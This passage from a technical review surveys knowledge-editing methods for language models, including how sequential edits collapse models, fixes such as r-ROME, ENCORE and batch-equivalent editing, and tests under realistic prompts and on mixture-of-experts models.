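Pretrained models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct about which month comes a given number of months after another. False answers further from the true ones deformed the ring of months in the hidden states more and lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test further. The ring also became more distorted in Mamba 2.8B, which is not a transformer. They then used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it placed 25 cities in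 other countries. Moving a city to the country furthest away in the model's representation caused only 15% more distortion than moving it to the nearest.

This experiment shows how one edit can harm facts about other entities. It doesn't show whether the old information is gone, because R measures hidden states computed after the edited layer, and subtracting the update would restore them all.

### Evidence that would separate the hypotheses

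A mask or prefix with no information about the old fact should recover it better from a model where the edit only suppressed it than from one where the edit replaced it, which should do no better than a model that never learned the fact. The most direct control would be to apply the same recovery method to a second model trained without the old fact, but none of these recovery studies does this. Even so, recovery on thousands of facts outside the training sets is much easier to explain if most of the old answers survive somewhere in the model.

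To find where the old answer comes from, a researcher could disable the edited layers, recover the old answer, and then disable other parts of the model until that answer disappears again. If it depended on late attention or on unedited MLPs, the edit would have left a second copy of the fact, or another route to it, untouched. Roughly a fifth of the facts did not come back with the learned prefix, and these failures are harder to interpret because either the edit destroyed the facts or the prefix was not good enough.

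A lasting edit should also make the model treat the new fact like one it learned in training. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models apply an inserted fact in related tasks, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally as they represent true statements. The researchers inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. AlphaEdit did poorly on all the tests, although it was at a disadvantage because they had to break detailed stories into single-sentence edits. Fine-tuning the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that presupposed the fact often worked, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. One model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Passing these tests would show that the new fact is well integrated, but only a failed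 attempt to recover the old fact, with a suitable control, would be evidence that it is gone.

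## Long sequences of edits and the loss of general ability

A model in regular use would need new corrections all the time. As edits accumulate, the model loses some of the facts inserted earlier and does worse on general tests. Eventually it stops producing fluent text and fails ordinary tasks, and new edits no longer work.

### The first reports

Two groups described the problem in January 2024. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested edited versions of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 on eight tasks unrelated to the edits, including arithmetic, summarisation and sentiment analysis. As the number of ROME edits grew, scores fluctuated and gradually fell. With MEMIT, scores usually fell as the batch of edits got larger, even though the model was updated only once.

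*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) applied sequences of single CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and tested new edits, earlier edits and four language tasks along the way. It found two phases of forgetting. At first the model slowly lost earlier edits, neighbouring facts and some general ability, while nearly every new ROME edit still worked. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 ROME edits, it abruptly lost almost everything.

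MEMIT lasted longer than ROME on GPT-J. Its abrupt phase began after about 1,400 edits, and before that the model had lost roughly a third as many earlier edits as with ROME. When Gupta and colleagues took the edit that had triggered ROME's collapse and applied it alone to an unedited model, it broke that model too. The edit that triggered MEMIT's collapse did no such harm to an unedited model, so MEMIT's collapse depended on the earlier edits.

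### Single edits that break a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched all of CounterFact for single edits that could break a model. To avoid running benchmarks after every edit, they measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to ordinary text. A perplexity of 68 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 68 tokens. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000.

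Using ROME to edit any one of 77 facts in GPT-2 XL damaged the model's general ability, as did editing any one of 85 facts in GPT-J or 21 in Llama-2-7B. The worst edit to GPT-2 XL raised perplexity from 68 to about 180,000. Accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense fell from 70.8% to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 44.6% to zero.

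The 85 facts in GPT-J make up one in every 258 CounterFact records, so a random sequence of edits would reach one of them after a few hundred edits. This fits the range in which Gupta and colleagues saw ROME collapse.

The usual editing scores can miss such a collapse. After one edit to GPT-2 XL, which assigned an Apple product to Microsoft, the model passed the specificity test and generated text with normal entropy, but its perplexity was 6,275. Average scores also hide these cases because so few facts cause them.

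Yang and colleagues also applied 107 edits in sequence, using either the hard facts or randomly chosen ordinary ones. Nearly every combination of editor and model collapsed within 60 hard edits. After 107 ordinary ROME edits, Llama-2-7B was almost unharmed. Yang and colleagues judged that MEMIT had also preserved the model's abilities on ordinary facts, but in their own results, accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%.

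### The fault in ROME's keys and its repair

The sudden collapses came mostly from the coding fault described in the ROME section. The original code used the averaged key k in some places and the bare-prompt key k° in others, so it divided the update by kᵀC⁻¹k°, which can be close to zero.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured this divisor in GPT-2 XL. Its average size was 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for the edits that broke the model. The numerator differed by only about a factor of two, so the divisor accounts for most of the enormous weight changes.

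Yang and colleagues also found why so few facts were affected. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a subject that was a single token at the very start of the prompt, such as "Canada". The first token can attend only to itself, and in these models its internal vectors differ sharply from those of later tokens. The bare-prompt key was computed at this first position, while the averaged key was computed from the same name after a random opening. Llama models mostly avoided this problem because their tokenizers put a special marker before the text, so the subject is never first. When the researchers removed the marker, these models collapsed as well. The 21 harmful edits in Llama-2-7B instead had subjects that ended in a full stop, and they remain unexplained.

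In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues fixed the code by using the averaged key throughout, a version they call r-ROME. They also tried p-ROME, which uses the bare-prompt key throughout and so also avoids the mismatch. The table shows GPT-J's results after 5,000 single edits in sequence, scored with the lenient pairwise rule.

| Version | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
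| Original ROME | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

With r-ROME, models no longer collapsed suddenly, but they still degraded gradually. When edits were made separately, specificity was 80.6%, and the model favoured the old object over the new one on neighbouring prompts by an average of 26 percentage points. After 5,000 sequential edits, that margin was 0.16 points. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the updates still grow and general ability still declines over long sequences.

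The repair also leaves the problem facts hard to edit. Using the same correction, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL's perplexity stayed near normal on these facts, but only 5.2% of the edits worked. The update was designed for the averaged key, and a prompt that opens with the subject produces a very different key. Putting a random opening before the test prompt raised the success rate to 100%.

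### How the edited matrix comes to dominate

The gradual damage is closely linked to growth in the norms of the edited weight matrices. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in steps of 100. MEMIT increased these norms to more than ten times their original values, and AlphaEdit roughly doubled them. The matrices in other layers did not change.

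A matrix with a larger norm produces longer output vectors, which take up a larger share of the final hidden state. The model rescales that state before using it, so the other layers' contributions shrink.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed to the final state on Wikipedia text by adding up the lengths of all the attention and MLP outputs. Layer 8, the last edited layer, accounted for about 1% of the total before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. After MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%, so most of the final state came from a few matrices that MEMIT had adjusted to produce particular facts.

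They call this effect "importance hacking" and argue that locate-then-edit methods rely on it to make edits succeed. Their measurements support the idea that the effect harms general ability, but are weaker evidence that edits need it, because limiting the growth made more edits succeed.

### ENCORE

Their method, ENCORE (Early stopping and Norm-Constrained Robust knowledge Editing), changes both stages of MEMIT. The first change is early stopping, which ends the search for the new vector as soon as the new object is the model's top choice after every random opening. The ordinary search continues well past that point. Unedited Llama-3-8B gave the facts it knew an average probability of 49%, while MEMIT raised the probability of inserted facts to 77%. Early stopping lowered the probability of inserted facts to 41% and cut MEMIT's time per edit by 61%.

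The second change adds a penalty on the size of the weight change, η‖Δ‖², to MEMIT's objective. The solution becomes

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + ηI)⁻¹

MEMIT makes its largest changes in directions that ordinary keys rarely use. ENCORE limits these changes by adding the same penalty, η, to every direction. AlphaEdit also uses a uniform penalty, but ENCORE keeps the covariance as well. The penalty applies to each update separately, so it slows the drift without pulling the weights back towards the original model.

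The results below are for Llama-3-8B after the full 10,000 edits, under the pairwise rule.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 466 |
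| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.5 | 565 |

In ENCORE, the norm penalty helped most in keeping the edits working, and early stopping helped most in keeping the text fluent. With both, the average score on six general tasks stayed close to that of the unedited model. Adding only early stopping to AlphaEdit raised its overall editing score almost to ENCORE's. On GPT-2 XL, ENCORE was barely better than plain MEMIT.

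The title's claim of no degradation holds only for those general tasks. In other tests described earlier, unedited LLaMA3-8B scores about 90% on specificity and 635 on fluency, so ENCORE's 60.1% and 524 are substantial losses. ENCORE also updated the model only 100 times, inserting 100 facts each time, which is an easier test than making 10,000 updates of one fact each.

### Three ways to handle earlier edits

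*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) studies that harder test. Liu and colleagues start from earlier results in which MEMIT can insert 10,000 facts in one batch and leave a working model, but fails long before that when the same facts are inserted one at a time. They compare three rules for adding the next fact. Let kₜ be its key and rₜ the desired change in output.

The first rule ignores earlier edits, as the original MEMIT does:

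Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + rₜkₜᵀ(C₀ + kₜkₜᵀ)⁻¹

The second adds a history term, which penalises changes to the outputs for every key edited so far. AlphaEdit and BetaEdit also include such a term.

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + rₜkₜᵀAₜ⁻¹, where Aₜ = C₀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ

The third reproduces what MEMIT would have computed had all t facts arrived together:

Wₜ = W₀ + BₜAₜ⁻¹, where Bₜ = r₁k₁ᵀ + … + rₜkₜᵀ

Both A and B are running sums, so the editor can add one term to each when a new fact arrives and does not need to store the old facts separately. Liu and colleagues call this batch-equivalent editing. With Δₜ for the total change Wₜ − W₀, the rule can also be written as a step from the previous solution:

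Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + (rₜ − Δₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹

This rule differs from the second only in subtracting Δₜ₋₁kₜ, the shift that earlier edits have caused in the output for the new key. If the fact needs a total change of 2 from the original model and earlier edits have moved that output by 0.5, the new step's target is the remaining 1.5.

The history rule would do the same if its target vₜ were fixed in advance, since the remaining gap would then be vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ. In practice, an ordinary sequential editor searches for each new value in the current model, so its targets change as the model drifts. The batch-equivalent editor instead takes every key and every wanted change from the unedited model.

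One drawback of matching the joint solution is that it treats all requests as true at once. If a country changes its prime minister twice, A and B contain both requests, and the solution is a compromise between them. An editor could subtract the outdated request's terms from A and B, but only if it had stored that request's key and intended change.

### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the norm of the edited matrix under each rule. Suppose no key is longer than κ and no wanted change is longer than ρ. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of C₀ and α a lower bound on the average squared component of the keys along any direction.

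| Rule | Most that t edits can add to the norm | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier edits ignored | ρt / (2√μ) | Linear |
| Earlier edits penalised | (ρκ/α)(1 + log t) | Logarithmic |
| Batch-equivalent | ρκ/α | Constant |

Without a history term, the limit on each step doesn't depend on the number of earlier edits, so t steps can add up to t times that limit. With a history term, A grows roughly in proportion to the number of edits, so step t can be no larger than a constant divided by t. The total over t steps therefore grows at most like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/t, which is roughly the logarithm of t. In the batch solution, B also grows at most in proportion to t, which cancels the growth of A.

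The proof that these limits can be reached uses a matrix with a single entry. Let every key equal 1, let C₀ equal 1, and let every edit request a change of 2. The total change to the weight is then:

| Edits | Earlier edits ignored | Earlier edits penalised | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 17.6 | 2.0 |

The values in the first two columns keep growing because each edit's target is 2 above the current output. In the last column, each edit's target is 2 above the original output, and repeating the edit changes little.

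### What the growth limits assume

The limits depend on two assumptions, the first being that keys and wanted changes stay bounded. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both can grow with the weights, and say this explains why the norm explodes shortly before collapse. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), which analyses the feedback behind Norm-Anchor Scaling, drops this assumption and predicts that the squared norm grows exponentially. The two results are compatible because growth can be linear while the wanted changes stay the same size, then become exponential once those changes grow with the weights.

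Batch-equivalent editing avoids this feedback by computing its keys and desired changes from the unedited model, so they cannot grow as edits accumulate. Avoiding the feedback may matter as much to the method's stability as its formula does.

The second assumption is that the edited keys eventually cover every direction, so that A grows in all of them. In LLaMA3-8B, 10,000 edits with one key each cannot cover all 14,336 directions, so A does not grow at all in some directions during the experiments. The limits can still hold there if α is small enough, but they become too loose to predict much. The evidence for the ranking of the three rules comes mainly from the experiments.

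### Ten thousand updates in practice

Liu and colleagues report that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after about 2,000 single edits. Edit success and accuracy at classifying sentiment both fell sharply. The limit depends on the set-up and the scoring rule. For example, in the test of Norm-Anchor Scaling, AlphaEdit lasted for about twice as many edits on LLaMA3-8B.

A cleaner comparison gives every method the same three treatments. Editors that ignored earlier edits typically degraded within a few hundred updates, those with a history term lasted for thousands, and the batch-equivalent versions lasted for all 10,000. MEMIT with a history term failed at around 6,000 edits, when its weight norm and loss of general ability rose sharply together. On GPT-J the norm swung up and down from one edit to the next, unlike the steady rise that Gupta and colleagues saw in Llama-3-8B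 with steps of 100.

The detailed results for batch-equivalent MEMIT are on Qwen3-8B, using CounterFact and the stricter top-answer rule:

| Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | MMLU | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 84.0 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 81.5 |

General ability held up well. All the general scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests tests of 200 questions, so a two-point drop on MMLU means little. The weights kept growing but did not explode. The norm of layer 4 rose from 170 to 212 between 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

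The long sequence did not cause most of the shortfall in generalisation, which was poor from the start and was the same 49.0% when all 10,000 facts were edited in a single batch. On LLaMA3-8B, batch-equivalent AlphaEdit did better, with 92.5% efficacy and 71.4% generalisation after 10,000 edits.

The low specificity of 8.8% is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues give no score for unedited Qwen3-8B, and unedited models also fail most of these prompts. In the same test, none of the edits made by SERAC, an external-memory editor, worked, so its specificity should be close to that of an unedited model. It scored 21.6% on LLaMA3-8B, 12.5% on GPT-J and 10.2% on GPT-2 XL. The BetaEdit paper reports a similar score, 21.8%, for unedited LLaMA3.

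On LLaMA3-8B, batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 20.8% after 10,000 edits, so it lost almost nothing by this measure. On Qwen3-8B, specificity fell by about a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, but any loss during the first 1,000 is unknown.

### Rounding errors and the single-layer limit

The equivalence with batch editing is exact on paper, but rounding errors accumulate if the editor updates its previous answer at every step. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of carrying out the calculation on Qwen3-8B, in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic:

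| Calculation | Efficacy after 2,000 edits | Efficacy after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Update both A⁻¹ and W from their previous values | 95.3 | 81.2 |
| Recompute A⁻¹, but update W from its previous value | 96.9 | 88.2 |
| Recompute W from the original weights | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| One joint batch | 97.6 | 91.3 |

Only the third version matched the batch. The paper's speed advantage applies to the first version, which is the least accurate. This version is the fastest because it never inverts a large matrix, and it took about 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit.

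The proof also requires the keys and desired changes to stay fixed. They do when only one layer is edited, but not in MEMIT's own multi-layer procedure, where each edit alters the keys in the layers above. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by giving each layer its own independent objective. "Batch-equivalent MEMIT" in those experiments therefore means MEMIT's formula without its way of dividing the change among layers.

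A separate test applied the full multi-layer procedure to Qwen3-8B with 10,000 edits. When each target was computed from the original model, efficacy on CounterFact was 89.7%, compared with 92.1% for a joint batch. Computing the targets from the current model raised efficacy to 93.8% on CounterFact and to 98.3% on zsRE, where the joint batch reached 91.3%. The method still works when layers depend on one another, but without the guarantee. The results also show that targets from the current model do not always cause instability, at least when the editor recomputes the weights from the originals each time.

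Some editors do not become less stable as edits accumulate. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that with a technique called lifelong normalisation, early edits stabilise the process and make later ones easier.

### Why RECT and PRUNE only delay collapse

A simpler approach, RECT, keeps the editing method unchanged and trims each update after computing it. It ranks the entries of the update by how much they would change the corresponding weights relative to their size, keeps the highest-ranked entries, and sets the rest to zero. Gu and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the side effects while preserving more than 94% of editing performance.

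PRUNE restrains the edited matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. A high condition number means the matrix amplifies some inputs far more than others. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), which introduced PRUNE, found that sharp rises in this number often came with rapid falls in general ability. Two later methods also constrain the update. AdaEdit drops its weakest components, and SPHERE keeps it away from the main directions of the original weights.

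None of these corrections changes how the editor chooses its next target. Suppose each update adds 1 to the drift and the model collapses when drift reaches 500. A correction that halves every update postpones collapse from 500 edits to 1,000, but drift still grows linearly with the number of edits. The next search also starts from a model in which the last edit is weaker, and the correction does not protect earlier edits.

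Liu and colleagues prove that trimming preserves the growth limit of whichever rule it follows, provided that it never enlarges an update. This result is limited, because growth can still be slower than an upper limit allows. They show that growth can reach the limit only when the correction's strength is set to zero, which turns the correction off.

All four corrections extended the usable sequence by at most a few hundred edits when added to a version of AlphaEdit without a history term on LLaMA3-8B, far less than the history term did. In the Norm-Anchor Scaling test, RECT and PRUNE lasted no longer than plain MEMIT on the same model. Stronger settings reduced the drift further but also removed more of each edit, until the edits failed.

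## Tests under ordinary conditions of use

Most editing benchmarks fix the wording of the prompt and the length of the answer. In ordinary use, people phrase questions in their own way, often inside a longer instruction, and the model has to write and end the answer on its own. Edits perform considerably worse under these conditions.

### Letting the model write its own answer

Teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer, can inflate an edit's score. Suppose an edit is meant to make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and each of the three names is one token. The edited model begins with "Albert", which the evaluator marks wrong. The evaluator then supplies "Wilhelm", and the model easily predicts "Conrad" and "Röntgen". The edit scores 67% when averaged over tokens, although the model would not have produced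 the name unaided.

Exact-match scores are not inflated in this way. If a model gets every token right under teacher forcing and always writes its most probable token, its unaided output would also begin with the correct answer. But these scores still don't measure what the model writes after the answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much test conditions matter. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and edited three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one fact at a time. They used only questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly, and tested each edit in two ways. The standard test presented the question alone, used teacher forcing, and scored the share of matching tokens. The realistic test put a short instruction before the question, let the model generate text until it produced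 a stop token, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answer.

Standard scores averaged about 96%, but six editors averaged 38.5% in the realistic test on Llama-2-7b-chat. GRACE and WISE, which store new facts in added memory, lowered that average with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%. The corrected version of ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, each about 37 points below its standard score.

Yang and colleagues varied the parts of the test separately to find the cause, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

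| Test | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| No teacher forcing | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| Answer no longer cut to the right length | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by 8 points and MEMIT's by 12, but letting the models keep writing after the answer lowered them more, by 23 and 18. Some models kept repeating the correct name, and others added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The search for the new value may contribute to this, because it rewards the new object regardless of what the model writes next. The new vector also stays at the subject's position, where it can keep promoting the object after the model has written it.

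The judge marked a correct answer wrong if the model repeated it, so some of these failures reflect how the model finishes rather than what it recalls, though a user would still see them. In the same study, ROME and MEMIT scored at most 0.2% on QAEdit after 1,000 successive edits, as expected from the collapse described in the previous section.

### Several edits to one subject

In the table above, putting an instruction before the question lowers the score of a single edit by only about 6 points. The drop is larger when an editor changes several facts about one subject. These facts share a key, so MEMIT-Merge, a version of MEMIT for this situation, searches for a single value that makes the model give each new object after the matching prompt.

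In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) tested MEMIT-Merge on S2RKE, a knowledge-editing benchmark. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, efficacy was 99.2% when the prompt used the edited wording, such as "The CEO of Apple is", and 75.5% when the prompt put a question inside an instruction to answer briefly.

They explain the failure with two measurements. The first is the activation deviation, which measures how far the edit's output moves when the wording changes:

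D = ‖Δ(k̃ − k)‖

Here k is the key from the edited prompt and k̃ is the key from the user's wording. For ROME's exact update, D is |1 − α| times the length of the intended change, where α is the fraction of that change that the update produces at k̃.

The second is the tolerance radius, R. To measure it, the researchers add random noise of increasing length to the new value and record the greatest length at which the model still reliably gives the new object after the edited prompt. They expect an edit to fail when D exceeds R.

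| Average over 200 samples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| R, one edit per subject | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| R, several edits per subject | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| D, with the key covariance | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| D, with the identity matrix instead | 17.4 | 2.2 |

R changes most, falling to a quarter of its single-edit level in Qwen and a sixth in Llama. Liu and colleagues suggest that single edits survive instructions largely because of the editing overfit described earlier. A value that has to support several answers cannot favour one so strongly.

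They attribute the smaller radius to a conflict between the facts, citing nearly perpendicular gradients for different facts. But perpendicular gradients do not oppose each other, because a small step that improves one fact leaves the other almost unchanged. The value still has to meet several independent requirements at once, which could leave less room for error.

#### The role of the covariance

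Keys for different wordings of the same fact differed only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92 in Qwen. Liu and colleagues argue that C⁻¹ magnifies this difference by emphasising rare directions.

Suppose C = diag(9, 0.1), the edited key is (3, 1) and the user's wording produces the key (3, 0.5). The cosine similarity between the two keys is 0.99. With the identity matrix in place of C, α is 0.95, so the user's wording loses 5% of the change. With C, α is 0.55 and the loss is 45%.

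The paper's general proof fails. It assumes that the difference between the keys is perpendicular to the edited keys after reweighting by C⁻¹, but then D would be close to zero. The measurements are better evidence, though they have limits. R uses noise in random directions, while a change of wording moves the output in a particular direction, so comparing their lengths cannot determine whether an individual edit will survive. In Llama, D also stayed above R when the identity matrix replaced the covariance, so removing the covariance was not enough to meet the paper's own condition.

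#### RoSE

The proposed remedy, RoSE (Robust Same-subject Editing), replaces C with the identity matrix in the weight update and searches for the value using eight wordings of each fact. It averages the gradients over the wordings of one fact before combining different facts. The table shows efficacy when the question appears inside an instruction.

| Editor | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
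|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.4 | 26.5 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 35.9 | 48.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 87.3 | 83.2 |

Removing either part of RoSE lowered the scores. Some of the improvement may come from training on more kinds of wording, though the test questions were not used in the search.

Specificity in Qwen2.5-7B was nearly the same with RoSE (63.3%) as with MEMIT-Merge (63.8%). Liu and colleagues conclude that the covariance is unnecessary because different subjects' keys are already almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04. Similar subjects' keys are further from perpendicular. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a similarity of about 0.5, and with either method, editing the iPhone 16's maker also changed the iPhone 11's.

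RoSE did much worse on facts about people when those facts came from long conversations. It raised the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 15.9% to 21.9% in Qwen and from 14.4% to 24.5% in Llama. It also needs all the facts about a subject at once, so it does not suit corrections that arrive over time.

### Other names and longer contexts

The key depends on more than the wording before the subject. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) also tested other names for the subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", and prompts with 512 tokens of unrelated text. They compared the new key with the edited one using k̃ᵀC⁻¹k, the numerator of α, scaled so that the original key scores 1.

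In LLaMA-2-7B, unrelated text reduced this similarity to between 0.2 and 0.9. Other names generally reduced it to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. These figures are compatible with the high cosine similarities that Liu and colleagues found, because their prompts kept the subject's name unchanged and ordinary cosine similarity omits the reweighting by C⁻¹.

Yan and colleagues also found high similarity between keys that should differ. They searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to those of CounterFact subjects, and the closest match for "Michael Jordan" was a passage ending in "Kobe", the name of another basketball player. For some subjects, then, the edited key is closer to an unrelated passage than to another name for the same subject.

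Their remedy, REP (Robust Edit Pathway), adds a small trained network that corrects the key before it reaches W:

k̂ = k + g(k) p(k)

The function p computes a correction, and the gate g determines whether to apply it to a given token. Training moves the keys from other names and contexts towards the edited key. The table shows success after single CounterFact edits to LLaMA-2-7B, on names and contexts that were not in REP's training data.

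| Prompt | ROME | ROME with REP | MEMIT | MEMIT with REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Another name for the subject | 62.6 | 75.5 | 73.4 | 84.4 |
| Unrelated text added | 89.8 | 91.3 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| Tokens of the name shuffled | 13.7 | 28.7 | 32.0 | 45.2 |

Failure on other names for the subject is the most important weakness, since people often use such names and ROME failed on more than a third of them. Failures on shuffled names such as "ia Sloven" show how sensitive keys are to token order, but they matter little in practice. REP lowered specificity by at most 1.6 points across the four editors tested. It requires extra training, and Yan and colleagues tested it only on single edits.

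### Half a million changes to Wikidata

Even if an edit survives new wordings, another way of updating the model may work better. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compares editing with retrieval and further fine-tuning. Its WikiBigEdit benchmark contains 506,035 question-answer pairs based on changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. The changes include recent events and new entries about old facts, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor. Before any update, five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters failed on 82% of the questions.

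- **Editing.** In Llama-2-7B, ROME, its corrected version and MEMIT all collapsed within a few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model within the first 10,000.
- **Retrieval.** Thede and colleagues stored every update as a question and answer, then put the two closest matches into the model's prompt. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the stored questions, 78.6% on rewordings and 66.2% on versions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate. After all the updates, answering took at most twice as long.
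- **Fine-tuning.** They trained small added matrices, a technique known as LoRA, on each period's changes. This worked fairly well for about 100,000 updates, after which accuracy fell to its original level or below. Blending each new set of matrices with the previous one kept accuracy stable through all eight periods.

Both kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the editing methods without slowing the model's answers. The retrieval result is partly due to the set-up, because the memory held the benchmark's own questions and answers. Finding a near-duplicate of a question is easier than finding the relevant passage in a collection of documents.

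Retrieval also barely helped with questions that combine two updated facts. The search found both facts for only 10% of these questions, probably because they leave out the name that links the two facts. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models rarely combined them.

The comparison by Thede and colleagues leaves out AlphaEdit and versions of MEMIT that protect earlier edits. These methods keep working through many more edits than the ones tested. But even the longest successful sequences described earlier, of about 21,000 edits, are only 4% of the length of WikiBigEdit.

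### Larger models and mixtures of experts

All four of these studies used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, apart from the RoSE test on a 14-billion-parameter model. Many current open models also have a different design, the mixture of experts. Each layer contains many MLPs, the experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token:

output = Σ gₙWₙkₙ

Each expert n has its own key kₙ and matrix Wₙ, and gₙ is the weight the router gives it. An editor therefore has to divide the change among several experts. An edit can also alter the inputs to later routers, which may then select different experts.

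In *MoEEdit*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give each expert its own version of AlphaEdit's projector and solve for one expert's update at a time while holding the others fixed. They made 1,000 edits, 50 at a time, to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token. The overlap between the experts selected before and after editing was 87% to 90%, compared with 73% to 74% without the projector. Fine-tuning reduced it to 24–31%.

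Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) ran MoEEdit on a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*. The table shows both papers' results on the standard metrics after 1,000 CounterFact edits.

| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Specificity before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 | 84.5 |
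| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93.4 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 85.9 |

MoEEdit protected neighbouring facts fairly well in all three models, but in GPT-OSS-20B the edits failed on more than half of paraphrases. Maksimov and colleagues also propose a faster editor, MoTE, which restricts the update to patterns that the experts' weights share. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, MoTE took 113 seconds instead of 717, excluding the search for new values, but efficacy fell to 89.2% and generalisation to 68.4%.

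Both papers rely on CounterFact and zsRE, so their results do not show how well the edits would work in freely written answers or inside a user's instructions. The benchmarks also do not test the edits when GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before answering, as it normally does. In the broader tests by Slocum and colleagues described earlier, AlphaEdit did poorly on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.
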